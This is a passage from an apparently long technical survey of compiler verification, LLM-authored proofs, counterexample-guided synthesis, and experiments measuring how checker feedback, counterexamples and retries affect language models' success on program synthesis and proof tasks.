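In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested both kinds of compiler with the same tool, Csmith, which writes random C programs. Each program prints a number summarising its calculations. A tester compiles each program with several compilers and compares the printed numbers. If one compiler's result differs from the majority's, that compiler is probably wrong, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer beforehand. The hard part is ensuring that each program has only one correct result. The C standard of the time listed 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, and Csmith's programs must not depend on any of them.

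Over three years the researchers reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another widely used open-source compiler. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without warning. One version of GCC compiled a comparison so that 1 was evaluated as greater than 255.

GCC and LLVM already had extensive test suites. When the researchers added random programs to those suites, the share of each compiler's source code that the tests executed hardly rose. The existing tests had run much the same code without triggering the bugs, so high coverage is weak evidence that a fixed suite is adequate.

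CompCert's bugs were all outside the proved translation. Six silent mistranslations came from the front end, which had no proof at the time. In one, the compiled program evaluated `-1 <= (1 && x)` as false, although the right-hand side can only be 0 or 1. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover C's rules for converting between integer types. Two other bugs came from the formal definition of PowerPC assembly, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction, and the assembler rejected the resulting code. About six years of processor time found no mistranslations in the proved middle of the compiler, where the other compilers had many of their bugs.

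CompCert performs fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM, so it has fewer places to go wrong. That is probably not the whole explanation, since GCC still had two mistranslation bugs and LLVM had nine with optimisation switched off. A more serious limitation is that Csmith could not generate floating-point arithmetic, recursion or several other features of C, so the test covered only part of what the theorem covers. Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, later wrote that confidence in CompCert also requires checking its formal models of C and of the processor, and that comparing it with other compilers is another way to look for errors.

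The unproved compilers also improved a great deal. LLVM 1.9 mistranslated about 0.2% of a million random programs. The rate rose to 7.5% in version 2.4 but fell to 0.0002% by version 2.8, after developers fixed dozens of bugs that Csmith exposed. Csmith generated the programs used both to find the bugs and to measure the improvement, so the rate may have fallen less on other kinds of program.

### Language models as authors of proofs and compilers

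Proof assistants make it safe to accept a proof from an unreliable author. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models, because if a model invents nonsense, the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

The largest example so far is in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Working with Theorem, a formal-methods company, Anthropic had its model Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries are part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs software on huge numbers of generated inputs to find bugs.

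According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, the method automatically converts each existing test into a formal specification. The test runs the library on one input after another, while the specification covers every input up to 64 megabytes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) says the property is that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

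These proofs are about the compiled code, so their validity does not depend on the compiler. If a compiler bug introduced a memory error, Claude could not complete the proof. This resembles proof-carrying code, an older method in which a program's supplier also provides a proof about it, so the user needs to trust only a small proof checker.

The proofs come to about 180 million lines of Rocq. According to OpenNET, the proof for a program of 18,000 instructions takes roughly 600,000 lines, 14 times the length of the whole early CompCert development. Proofs on this scale are practical only because no person has to write or read them. While writing the proofs, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that years of testing with random inputs had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

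The guarantee applies to a formal model of Linux on RISC-V processors and does not cover multithreading, dynamic linking or misbehaving hardware. Other processors could be covered in principle, but they are difficult to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof for an entire Linux process on x86, a far more common architecture, although again without dynamic linking. Software outside a proof can still fail. Random testing of a verified compression library, reported on kirancodes.me, exposed a buffer overflow in the runtime system beneath it.

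The property is also weak. A compiler that folds -7/2 to -4 exits normally, so a proof of this kind would not rule out the bug. Anthropic's project included some stronger proofs. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format conforms to the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that the interpreter follows the semantics of CPython, the standard implementation. A comparison on more than 1.7 million random programs found agreement in 99.95% of cases, and the disagreements were all known edge cases. This testing helped check the specification, which the proof assumes is correct.

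Other researchers are automating proofs about compilers. Chlipala (2026), in *Automatic Checking of Compiler Correctness with E-Graphs*, described a tool that can prove a compiler correct from its definition, without human hints, even when the compiler's language is new to the tool. An e-graph is a data structure that compactly stores many equivalent ways of writing an expression, so the tool can search for a chain of equalities between a program and its translation. So far this works for functional-language compilers, which Chlipala noted look little like GCC. These compilers keep every intermediate version of a program in a form that rules out crashes.

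The C compiler that Claude agents wrote early in 2026 was checked only by tests and has no proof of correctness. Its design is comparable to CompCert's. Leroy described CompCert's methods as textbook technology from the early 1990s, and Willison, in *The Claude C Compiler*, quotes LLVM creator Chris Lattner's review, which likens the agents' compiler to "a competent textbook implementation". The agents took two weeks and just under $20,000, while CompCert took three person-years.

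Carlini put most of the effort into those tests, reasoning that agents will solve the wrong problem unless the checker is nearly perfect. At first, each agent could pick a different failing test from existing suites. This stopped working when the agents began to compile the Linux kernel, which is effectively one large test. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes.

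Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference. A script compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had probably compiled its files correctly. If not, the script could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow down the fault. This let the agents fix different bugs in different files at the same time. But a working kernel is a coarse test, and the finished compiler still had the mistranslation bugs that Regehr later found.

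### How the guarantees compare

| Method | What it covers | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about the compiler | Every program it compiles | The formal definitions, the unproved parts and the proof assistant |
| Proof about each output | One compiled program, for every input within the proof's limits | The same, for that program |
| Gold-standard tests | The listed inputs | The expected outputs, and that other inputs behave like the listed ones |

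This ranking is by scope, so for someone who needs only one program, a verified validator's acceptance is as good as a proof about the whole compiler. The ranking also assumes that all three methods check the same property. A proof that the compiler never crashes would not reveal the folding bug, which a single test on -7 and 2 catches.

At every level, the guarantee comes from the checker's ability to reject. CompCert's register check returns true or false, and false stops the compilation. The check doesn't tell the colouring code which variables conflicted, and the colouring code doesn't run again. Proof assistants do return error messages, which help whoever is writing the proof, but a proof that passes would be just as valid without them. Compiler verification is therefore much better evidence for the value of a separate checker than for the value of feedback.

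Explanations become useful when someone has to repair the compiler. GCC's and LLVM's developers received the programs their compilers had mistranslated, and Carlini's agents learned which files were at fault. Neither project measured how many of the same bugs a developer or agent would have fixed if told only that the compiler's output was wrong.

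## Counterexample-guided refinement

In counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), a method of program synthesis, each failed check returns an input on which the candidate program is wrong, and every later candidate must handle that input correctly. Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues introduced the method in 2006 in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*. In their system, a programmer wrote a partial program, called a sketch, and a separate specification, and the computer filled in the gaps in the sketch.

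### The algorithm

Course slides from the University of Washington state the synthesis problem in one line:

`∃ P. ∀ x. φ(x, P(x))`

The task is to find a program P such that the specification φ holds for every input x and the output P(x). Having to cover every input makes the search hard, so counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) searches using a short list of examples and adds to the list only when a candidate turns out to be wrong. It starts with φ, a set of candidate programs and a list E of inputs, which may be empty.

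1. **Synthesis.** Find a candidate P that satisfies φ on every input in E. If there is none, stop and report that no candidate meets the specification.
2. **Verification.** Search all inputs for one on which P violates φ. If there is none, return P.
3. **Refinement.** Add the violating input to E and go back to step 1.

If the set of candidates is finite, the loop must stop, because each counterexample permanently rules out at least the candidate that produced it. With infinitely many candidates, the loop may run forever, because there can always be another wrong program to try.

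### A run on constant folding

Suppose the program to find is the compiler's folding function for 64-bit signed integers. The specification requires the function to return the quotient truncated toward zero. It excludes zero divisors and the one overflow case, dividing the most negative number by -1, because C leaves both undefined. E starts with the pair (7, 2).

| Round | Candidate | Counterexample | Result | Required |
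|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `left // right` | (-7, 2) | -4 | -3 |
| 2 | `int(left / right)` | (2⁵³+1, 1) | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³+1 |
| 3 | Divide absolute values, restore the sign | None | | |

The second candidate handles -7/2 correctly. Python's `/` gives the floating-point number -3.5, and `int` drops the fraction to give -3. But a floating-point number has only 53 bits of precision, so 2⁵³+1 rounds to 2⁵³. The candidate is right for every dividend up to 2⁵³ in size, so tests on 32-bit numbers would never expose the error. Random 64-bit pairs would almost never expose it either, because their quotients are usually small, and floating-point arithmetic handles small quotients well. A verifier that models rounding can search for the failure directly.

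The third candidate is:

```
q = abs(left) // abs(right)
return -q if (left < 0) != (right < 0) else q
```

Rounding down and truncating give the same result when neither number is negative, so this is correct for every pair that the specification covers. Rigo's repair to cffi would also pass, and CEGIS returns whichever correct candidate it finds first.

The run is short because the candidates are sensible. If step 1 could return any program, it might return `//` with a special case for (-7, 2), then `//` with two special cases, and so on for an astronomical number of rounds. Synthesis tools therefore restrict the form of the candidates, for example with a sketch.

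Success guarantees only that the candidate meets the stated specification. The third candidate could still crash the compiler on a legal program, because a C program may contain `1/0` in a branch that never runs, and Python raises an error when it divides by zero.

### Refining the checker's model instead

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) has a similar name, but it changes the checker's model of the program rather than the program itself. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues presented the method in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000).

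Many programs have too many possible states to check one by one, so the checker examines a simplified model, called an abstraction. As Kroening, Groce and Clarke describe it, the abstraction must be safe by construction, meaning that it allows everything the program can do, and perhaps more. If the model never violates the specification, neither does the program. But a counterexample found in the model may be spurious, meaning that it exists only in the model.

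Suppose a program uses integer division to set q to 7/2 and later divides by q, and the checker has to show that it never divides by zero. If the checker's model records only the sign of each number, a positive number divided by a positive number can be zero, so the checker produces a counterexample with q = 0. This counterexample is spurious because q is 3 in the real program. The checker can rule it out by refining its model to also record whether the dividend is at least as large as the divisor. In the version of this loop in RWTH Aachen's *Static Program Analysis* (2011), the checker reports an error and stops if the counterexample is real, and refines the model and tries again if it is spurious.

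CEGIS has no step for recognising a spurious counterexample. If the verifier wrongly reported that -7/2 should be -4, step 1 would permanently rule out every correct folding function.

### What the theory proves

In *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, Jha and Seshia (2015) rule out this danger by assuming that the oracle, which acts as the checker, answers every query correctly. This is a stronger requirement than soundness, since a sound checker may reject correct candidates. The generator, which they call the learner, receives examples of correct behaviour as well as counterexamples. It succeeds if, after finitely many examples, it settles on a correct program and never changes it, even if it does not recognise that it has finished.

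Jha and Seshia examined whether the choice of counterexample affects which families of programs a learner can identify, when there are infinitely many candidates. They compared three restricted oracles with one that may return any counterexample:

| Counterexamples the oracle may return | Learner with unlimited memory | Learner with limited memory |
|---|---|---|
| Only the smallest | Equally powerful | Equally powerful |
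| Only those below a fixed size | Less powerful | Less powerful |
| Only those smaller than some correct example already given | Less powerful | Neither more nor less powerful |

Receiving the smallest counterexample instead of an arbitrary one does not expand what a learner can learn, because given any counterexample, it can query each smaller behaviour in turn until it finds the smallest one that is wrong. Jha and Seshia did not analyse whether small counterexamples make the loop faster.

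A simple case shows why a limit on the size of counterexamples matters. Suppose the correct set is either all the whole numbers from 0 upward or only those up to some unknown maximum. Correct examples alone can never settle which, since a larger number may always come later. If the learner proposes "all the numbers", an unrestricted oracle settles it at once by returning a number above the maximum, if a maximum exists. An oracle that can return only numbers below 1,000 is no help when the maximum is 5,000. One that can return only numbers smaller than those already seen is no help either, because all of these are in the set. The second folding candidate is a practical version of the problem, since a verifier that searched only 32-bit operands would accept it.

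The entry for limited memory in the last row is surprising, because restricting the oracle lets the learner identify some families that it otherwise could not. A learner with limited memory forgets its early examples, but this oracle's answers depend on the largest correct example it has given, so the learner can in effect use the oracle as extra memory. The learner proposes larger and larger behaviours known to be wrong, and the point at which the oracle stops returning them shows how large the forgotten examples were. It can then check the smaller behaviours one by one.

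When the set of candidates C is finite, the loop always stops, and the question becomes how many examples it needs. Jha and Seshia give a lower bound for the case in which the specification allows exactly one program. The bound is the teaching dimension:

`TD(C) = max over c in C of (length of the shortest list of examples that only c fits)`

The teaching dimension is the number of examples an ideal teacher would need for the program that is hardest to teach. No loop of this kind can guarantee success with fewer. For a set containing only the three folding functions, the teaching dimension is 1. For example, the pair -(2⁶⁰+1) and 3 rules out both wrong functions at once, whereas the run above used two counterexamples.

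The bound can also be very large. Suppose the candidates are one correct function and a million others, each wrong on a different pair of operands. Each example rules out at most one wrong function, so even an ideal teacher needs a million examples. Jha and Seshia also prove that finding the smallest sufficient set of examples is NP-hard, so a practical verifier can't be expected to find it.

### A language model can repeat its mistakes

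The learner in this theory fits, by definition, every example it has received, but a language model can read a counterexample in its prompt and then propose a program that fails on it, or even the same program again. If the verifier is sound, any program the loop returns still meets the specification. The argument that the loop must stop no longer works, though, because the model can return to a candidate that a counterexample has already refuted.

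In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) asked models to infer regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. For example, `[0-9]+` describes every string of one or more digits. The models sometimes returned expressions that did not fit examples already in the prompt.

Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction*, counted how often a repair undid earlier progress. Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote regular expressions for 30 English descriptions, each with 24 tests. Its revisions fixed 311 failing tests and broke 99 that had passed. This is only weak evidence that the model was inconsistent, because it saw at most four failed tests per turn. Many of the 99 may be tests it had never seen, which even a perfectly consistent learner can break.

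One way to restore consistency is to check each candidate against the old counterexamples before sending it to the verifier. Liu and colleagues did this with an inner repair loop, which prompted the model again if its expression was invalid or misclassified a known string. Without the loop, success fell from 85.7% to 66.7% on expressions with two levels of nested repetition, and from 76.2% to 66.7% on those with three. Each figure comes from 21 runs, so the second difference is only two runs. The loop also uses extra model calls, but extra candidates alone probably don't explain the gain, because success was only 61.9% at both levels when the researchers generated ten candidates at once and kept the one that fit best.

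A stricter method makes the restrictions binding. In *Towards Certificate-Driven Software Porting*, Jha, Ghosh and Ganesh (2026) used a language model to translate two functions of the particle-physics simulator Geant4 to run on graphics processors. Their method, Certificate-Driven Evolutionary Search, turns a failed candidate into a certificate that records which choices conflicted, which requirement they violated and the evidence for the violation. Ordinary code checks the resulting restriction and then enforces it, so a later candidate that repeats the conflict is sent back for repair or discarded. This resembles clause learning in logic solvers, which derive a new constraint from each dead end to avoid reaching it again.

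In a test on execution settings, certificates raised the share of proposals that compiled and passed the correctness checks from 55% to 90%. Total model cost rose from $0.0535 to $0.0782, but the cost per passing proposal fell by 10.7%. Certificates mainly reduced the number of failed proposals. The best program found with them was hardly any faster, with a throughput gain of 68.6% compared with 66.5% without them.

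It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from enforcement, because certificates also added feedback to the model's prompt, and the test introduced both changes together. The test may also have been very small, since every reported share is a multiple of 5%, as it would be if each arm had only 20 proposals.

### How much counterexamples help a language model

Liu and colleagues' regular expressions are a good test of how much counterexamples help because verification is exact. An algorithm can decide whether two regular expressions describe the same set of strings and, if not, produce strings on which they differ. The baseline received randomly chosen strings, each labelled as inside or outside the target set. The counterexample arm also received labels, so the main difference was which strings the model was given. The table shows the success rates of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI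 model, on the hardest group in each of two collections.

| Collection | Random strings | Counterexamples | Counterexamples, reflection and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple expressions | 3.2% | 23.8% | 38.1% |
| Extended expressions | 38.9% | 68.5% | 74.1% |

The size of the gain depended on the model. On simple expressions with three levels of nested repetition, the full method raised gpt-oss-120b from 19.0% to 76.2%, but Qwen3-235B only from 14.3% to 38.1%. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, which already solved 75.0% with random strings, rose to 85.7%.

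In these clustered counterexamples, one pattern stood for many strings that failed in the same way. For example, `S[0-9]#run` stands for ten strings. When the researchers used individual strings instead, success at two levels of repetition fell from 85.7% to 47.6%. A cluster can rule out more candidates at once because it contains as much information as many ordinary counterexamples.

Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy found an even larger effect. Within four turns, the model solved 27 of 30 tasks when given counterexamples, 8 when asked in general terms to correct itself, and 7 when told only how many tests had failed. But the tests that supplied the counterexamples also decided whether a task was solved. In a longer run, all 30 expressions passed these tests. The researchers then searched for new strings that the expressions got wrong and allowed up to two more repairs, after which seven expressions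 still had errors.

Some of the descriptions were also too vague to determine an answer. One required a "lower-case letter, letter, or character", but the test answers evidently did not count every symbol as a character. In such cases, a counterexample gives the model information about the task that it could not have worked out from the description.

Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026), in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, applied the loop to larger programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote functions that score the states of a planning puzzle such as Sokoban, where lower scores should mean that the goal is nearer. The specification required that a solver never get stuck before the goal if it always moves to a state with a lower score. When a function failed, the model received the state where the solver got stuck and the scores of all the states it could have moved to. The prompt also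 contained every earlier function and its failure.

The loop needed an average of 3.4 candidates per run, compared with 25 for an older method that generates functions independently and keeps the best. Part of this reduction comes from stopping early, since the older method always generates all 25, even if the first is perfect. The verifier was not sound, because it counted a check that ran out of time as a pass, but the functions still met the specification on nearly all of the test puzzles, which were mostly much larger than the training ones.

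### Counterexamples to proofs

The hard part of a proof about a program is often finding a loop invariant, a statement that is true when the loop starts and stays true after each pass. When the loop ends, the invariant must also imply the result being proved.

*EXVERUS* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses counterexamples to repair proofs for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Verus often reports little more than which condition failed. In one case, its solver returned "unknown" on a 7,083-line query. ExVerus prompts the language model to write a much smaller query about the failure, and a solver then finds concrete values, such as a list [-1, -1] with a recorded maximum of 0.

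The model next judges whether the program could ever reach that state. If it could, the invariant is false and needs replacing; otherwise, the invariant is too weak to exclude the state and needs strengthening. An unreachable state is much like a spurious counterexample in CEGAR, except that the remedy is to change the proof.

Because a language model writes the query, the counterexample may be wrong. When the error is in an invariant, ExVerus checks the counterexample by having Verus examine one pass of the loop, starting from the counterexample's values. It does not check counterexamples produced for other kinds of errors. A wrong counterexample can waste an attempt, but it can't get a false proof accepted, since Verus checks the final proof.

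With Claude Sonnet 4.5, counterexamples did little until the rest of the system was in place:

| Method | VerusBench (146 tasks) | HumanEval (68 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Error messages only | 83.6% | 29.4% |
| Counterexamples with a general repair prompt | 84.9% | 29.4% |
| Full ExVerus | 88.4% | 41.2% |

The full system adds checks on the counterexamples and separate instructions for each kind of repair. It also generates several repairs and, for invariant errors, ranks them by how many counterexamples they fix. In a test on 187 proofs that each had one faulty invariant, 64% of repairs that fixed at least one counterexample passed Verus, compared with 39% of those that fixed none. Showing the model ten counterexamples rather than one raised the number of completed proofs only from 100 to 106. For Sonnet, counterexamples may therefore have been more useful for choosing among repairs than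 for writing them. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the opposite pattern on DafnyBench, an easier set of 67 tasks. Counterexamples with the general prompt raised its success rate from 73.1% to 88.1%, and the full system did not raise it further.

A counterexample shows that an invariant fails but not why the model thought it would work. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents LORIS, a tool that checks the model's reasoning. When an invariant fails, LORIS asks the model to prove the failed condition step by step, has a model translate each step into a logical implication, and checks each implication with a solver.

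In one example, a loop runs while j ≤ m and increases j by 1 each time. The model's proof included the step that j must equal m+1 when the loop ends. The solver found that this does not follow, because the loop's ending shows only that j > m. LORIS reported the faulty step, and the model added the missing condition, j ≤ m+1.

With GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 of 460 C programs at least once in five runs and succeeded in 93.1% of runs overall. Two earlier tools that return counterexamples succeeded in 84.6% and 84.9% of runs. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback, since those tools also use symbolic methods to assemble invariants from pieces. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, one of those tools did slightly better than LORIS, at 82.6% against 81.9%.

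The evidence that the loop as a whole helped is better. On 140 of the programs, GPT-4.1 failed its first attempt in all five runs and succeeded only after feedback. More attempts without feedback might have solved some of these, but a model that fails five times out of five probably has a low chance of success on each try.

The feedback was not always accurate. The researchers checked 108 of the translated steps by hand and found 90 correct, so LORIS can report an error that the model did not make. LORIS also can't correct a mistaken view of the whole program. In one failure, GPT-4.1 assumed that a variable could become negative, although the branch that would make it negative could never run. It kept adjusting the invariants for negative values and never dropped the assumption. In another, when the loop didn't preserve an invariant, the model weakened or deleted it, which left too little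 to prove the final result.

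## Which part of the loop produces the gain

Studies of checked loops often report only the difference between a single unaided attempt and the complete loop, which can be very large. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026) gave 16 language models access to a C compiler on 699 tasks from Rosetta Code, a website of programming problems solved in many languages. The models had between 135 million and 70 billion parameters. Each model had one attempt per task without the compiler and up to five with it. If a program failed to compile, the model received the program and the error message before trying again.

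The share of programs that compiled rose for every model, by between 5.3 and 79.4 percentage points. Llama 3.3, the largest model, went from 92.0% to 99.9%. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 gained the most, from 18.0% to 97.4%, a higher share than any model reached without a compiler.

Error messages may have had little to do with Qwen 3's improvement. Its second output differed from its first by 338 lines on average, while the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 changed only five or six. Unlike the first prompt, the retry prompt asked for the program in a marked code block, which the extraction software looked for. Asking again with only that sentence added might have produced much of the gain. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) lists format correction, resampling and extra computation among the effects that inflate simple comparisons of this kind.

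Compiling is also a much weaker standard than doing the task. Kjellberg and colleagues hand-checked all 16 models' programs for three tasks, 48 programs in each condition. With the compiler, the number of incorrect programs fell from 26 to 14, but the number of correct ones rose only from 12 to 16. Most of the improvement was from incorrect to partly correct.

Feedback can also arrive before the model has finished writing. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks a Rust program as the model writes it. An ordinary compiler rejects unfinished programs, so the tool closes any open brackets, fills the missing parts with placeholders that fit any type, and compiles the result. It is designed to reject a partial program only if no continuation could make it valid. After a rejection, the model receives the error and starts again.

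The researchers tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.3 Codex. One task was to translate C libraries into Rust, and the other was to use library functions that had recently changed. These are the averages over all models and both tasks:

| | No feedback | Feedback on complete programs | Feedback during writing as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to compile | 65.9% | 20.7% | 13.1% |
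| Passed the task's tests | 26.4% | 59.5% | 63.0% |

Most of the gain comes from adding feedback on complete programs, but this was measured by comparing a single attempt with up to 15 or 20 rounds of repair. Comparing feedback on complete programs with feedback during writing is fairer, since both had the same limit on rounds. Feedback during writing typically arrived 3 lines after the error instead of 89, and an average report contained 5.5 errors instead of 13.8. *Generative Compilation* reports that this earlier, shorter feedback raised the pass rate by 3.5 points. Abandoning a program partway through also gives the model a fresh start, which may account for some of this small gain.

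### Splitting up GPT-4's gains

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, ran an early experiment that separates attempts, selection and feedback. Their model was GPT-4, so the scores are now of historical interest, but the comparison is still instructive. They used 100 problems of each of four kinds:

- **Game of 24:** combine four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24.
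- **Graph colouring:** colour a small graph, the same problem that a compiler solves when it assigns registers.
- **Blocksworld:** list the moves that turn one arrangement of blocks into another.
- **Mystery Blocksworld:** solve the same kind of puzzle with its terms replaced by unrelated words, so that one action is called "succumb".

Sound checkers exist for all four. In the feedback conditions, GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds and had access to all its earlier answers. Depending on the condition, the checker reported only that the last answer was wrong, identified the first error, or listed every error. In the resampling conditions, the checker only determined when to stop.

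| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| Most common of 15 answers, no checker | 6% | 14% | 42% | 4% |
| GPT-4 checks its own answers | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Up to 15 resamples, sound checker | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
| Up to 25 resamples, sound checker | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |
| Sound checker says only "wrong" | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
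| Sound checker names the first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Sound checker lists all errors | n/a | 34% | 83% | 6% |

In Blocksworld, taking the most common of 15 answers raised success only from 40% to 42%. Letting a sound checker pick out a correct answer raised it to 68%. Extra attempts therefore helped mainly because a reliable checker could recognise a correct one.

Naming the first error raised success further, from 68% to 87%. Of the 47-point gain over a single attempt, 28 points came from resampling with a checker and 19 from switching to first-error feedback. With 100 problems, the 19-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

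However, unlike the resampling prompts, the feedback prompts contained GPT-4's earlier answers as well as the error message, and those answers could help or hinder it. The "wrong" and first-error conditions both included the earlier answers, so the 27-point difference between them isolates the effect of the message's content. The 19-point figure is the relevant one for a designer deciding whether to replace resampling with feedback, since the 27-point figure applies to a loop that already shows the model its old answers.

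Outside Blocksworld, naming the error made little difference. Compared with saying only "wrong", it raised the score by two points in Game of 24 and lowered it by one in graph colouring and two in Mystery Blocksworld, differences that could easily be due to chance. The benefit may depend partly on how much of the old answer the model can keep. If the fifth move in a Blocksworld plan is illegal, the first four are legal, and the model can try to continue from there. Knowing that 1+1+4+6 is 12 gives the model very little help in finding an expression that makes 24. In graph colouring, changing one point to fix a clash may cause another.

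Mystery Blocksworld complicates that explanation because it has the same structure as Blocksworld, and its error messages rule out just as much. GPT-4 could apparently use the messages only when they were about familiar things such as blocks and tables.

When GPT-4 checked its own answers, it did worse than a single attempt on three of the four kinds of problem. When tested as a checker, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery Blocksworld plans. A loop with such a checker discards correct answers and keeps generating new ones. GPT-4 was a better judge in Blocksworld, where it rejected about 15% of correct plans. Self-checking raised success there to 55%, still below what resampling with a sound checker achieved.

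### The cost of showing a model its failed attempt

Verma's finding that small models did better with plain retries than with test feedback leaves open whether the feedback was useless or the failed program was harmful. A further condition helps to answer this. It showed the model its failed program and said only that the program was incorrect. The table gives success after up to eight retries:

| Model size | Plain retry | Failed program and notice | Failed program and test results |
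|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% |
| 7 billion | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% |

Showing the test results made no statistically detectable difference to success at any model size, but showing the failed program clearly lowered it in the two smaller models. When these models saw their failed program, 33–68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2–14% of plain retries. Verma calls this anchoring. Success fell more in weaker models, probably because their first attempts were worse starting points.

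*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) also compared real test results with a placebo in small code models. İşcan concluded that the results of running the code helped and that seeing the failed code again did not. But *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (Li and Li, 2026) reports that feedback and plain resampling produced equal numbers of successes in İşcan's main sample.

Li and Li's own experiment, which used problems in the proof assistant Lean, shows how both findings can hold. They gave each model one of its own failed proofs, with or without Lean's error message. In other conditions, they substituted a failed proof or an error message from a different problem. They asked for a correct, complete proof in every prompt, and in every condition except the first they also told the model that an earlier attempt had failed. The table shows how many problems each model solved within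 four samples.

| Also in the prompt | Qwen3.6-27B (167 problems) | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B (137 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even the notice | 45 | 34 |
| Notice only | 33 | 35 |
| Its failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Its failed proof and the right error message | 40 | 12 |
| Its failed proof and a similar message from another problem | 27 | 12 |
| The right error message, no proof | 41 | 30 |
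| A similar message from another problem, no proof | 47 | 32 |
| A failed proof from another problem | 42 | 33 |

Qwen solved 45 problems when it was simply asked again, without seeing its failed proof. It solved 18 when it saw the failed proof alone and 40 when it also saw the error message. A mismatched message helped much less, so the content mattered, but the error message mostly undid the damage from showing the failed proof. If the researchers had always shown the failed proof, the error message would have looked extremely useful.

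Most of this recovery came from 50 problems where the failed proof used obsolete Lean 3 syntax. Seeing such a proof led Qwen to write more Lean 3, and the error message flagged the outdated parts. On the other 117 problems, the message raised the number solved only from 10 to 15. DeepSeek-Prover did not benefit from the error message. When it saw its own failed proof, it copied the proof exactly in 61% of samples.

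Li and Li also let each model make up to 64 attempts on 11 problems. Plain retrying succeeded 62.8% of the time for Qwen, while repair with error messages succeeded 44.5% of the time. For DeepSeek-Prover, the figures were 75.3% and 24.5%. With only 11 problems, chance could plausibly explain the difference for Qwen, but not for DeepSeek-Prover. Comparing the methods by number of attempts also favours repair, because Qwen's repair prompts averaged about 9,100 tokens (the units of text that a model processes), compared with 115 for a plain retry.

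These results support removing the failed proof from the prompt, at least for models like these. Without that proof, the correct error message did no better than one from another problem, so the results don't show that error messages are worth keeping once the proof is removed.

### Messages that supply missing facts

The content of feedback had a much larger effect in Ray and Goyal's text-adventure games. With their system, VeriHarness, the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, won 8 of 50 games when it received the raw error message and 9 when the feedback also gave the location of the failure and the rejected command. It won 29 when the feedback also listed commands that the game would accept. The larger model showed the same pattern.

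In one game, the larger model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The open command failed because the chest was already open. The feedback listed 12 acceptable commands, including `take spork from type 4 chest`. The model used that exact command in its next plan and won.

The original plan was sensible, but the model seems to have lacked two facts, that the chest was open and that the game called it a "type 4 chest". Being told only that the second command had failed gave it neither fact, which would explain why the location of the failure alone helped so little. The need for those facts would also explain why it made almost no difference whether the same facts were presented as named JSON fields or as ordinary prose.

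VeriHarness is therefore good evidence that a checker can supply knowledge, but weak evidence that feedback closes the understanding-execution gap, because a model that doesn't know the state of the chest isn't failing to act on what it knows. To separate the two effects, Ray and Goyal would have needed to give the model the list of acceptable commands without rejecting a command first. The list also reduced an open-ended problem to a choice among at most 12 options, in games that took only two steps to solve.

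More attempts did not make up for the missing facts. On 15 of the games, the larger model won 4 with the raw error message, whether it had four calls or eight. With the list, it won 11 with four calls and 12 with eight. These runs always took the model's most probable output, which limits how much retries can differ. With random sampling on 20 games, the list still raised wins from 5 or 6 per run to between 14 and 16.

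Both models date from 2024 and ran in compressed form to save memory. A stronger model might have explored the room or guessed the command from the game's text. The effect also depends on the checker finding a failure. On 15 short Python tasks, the larger model passed the one visible test every time, so it never received any feedback. One of its programs later failed hidden tests.

### The same requirements before and after a failure

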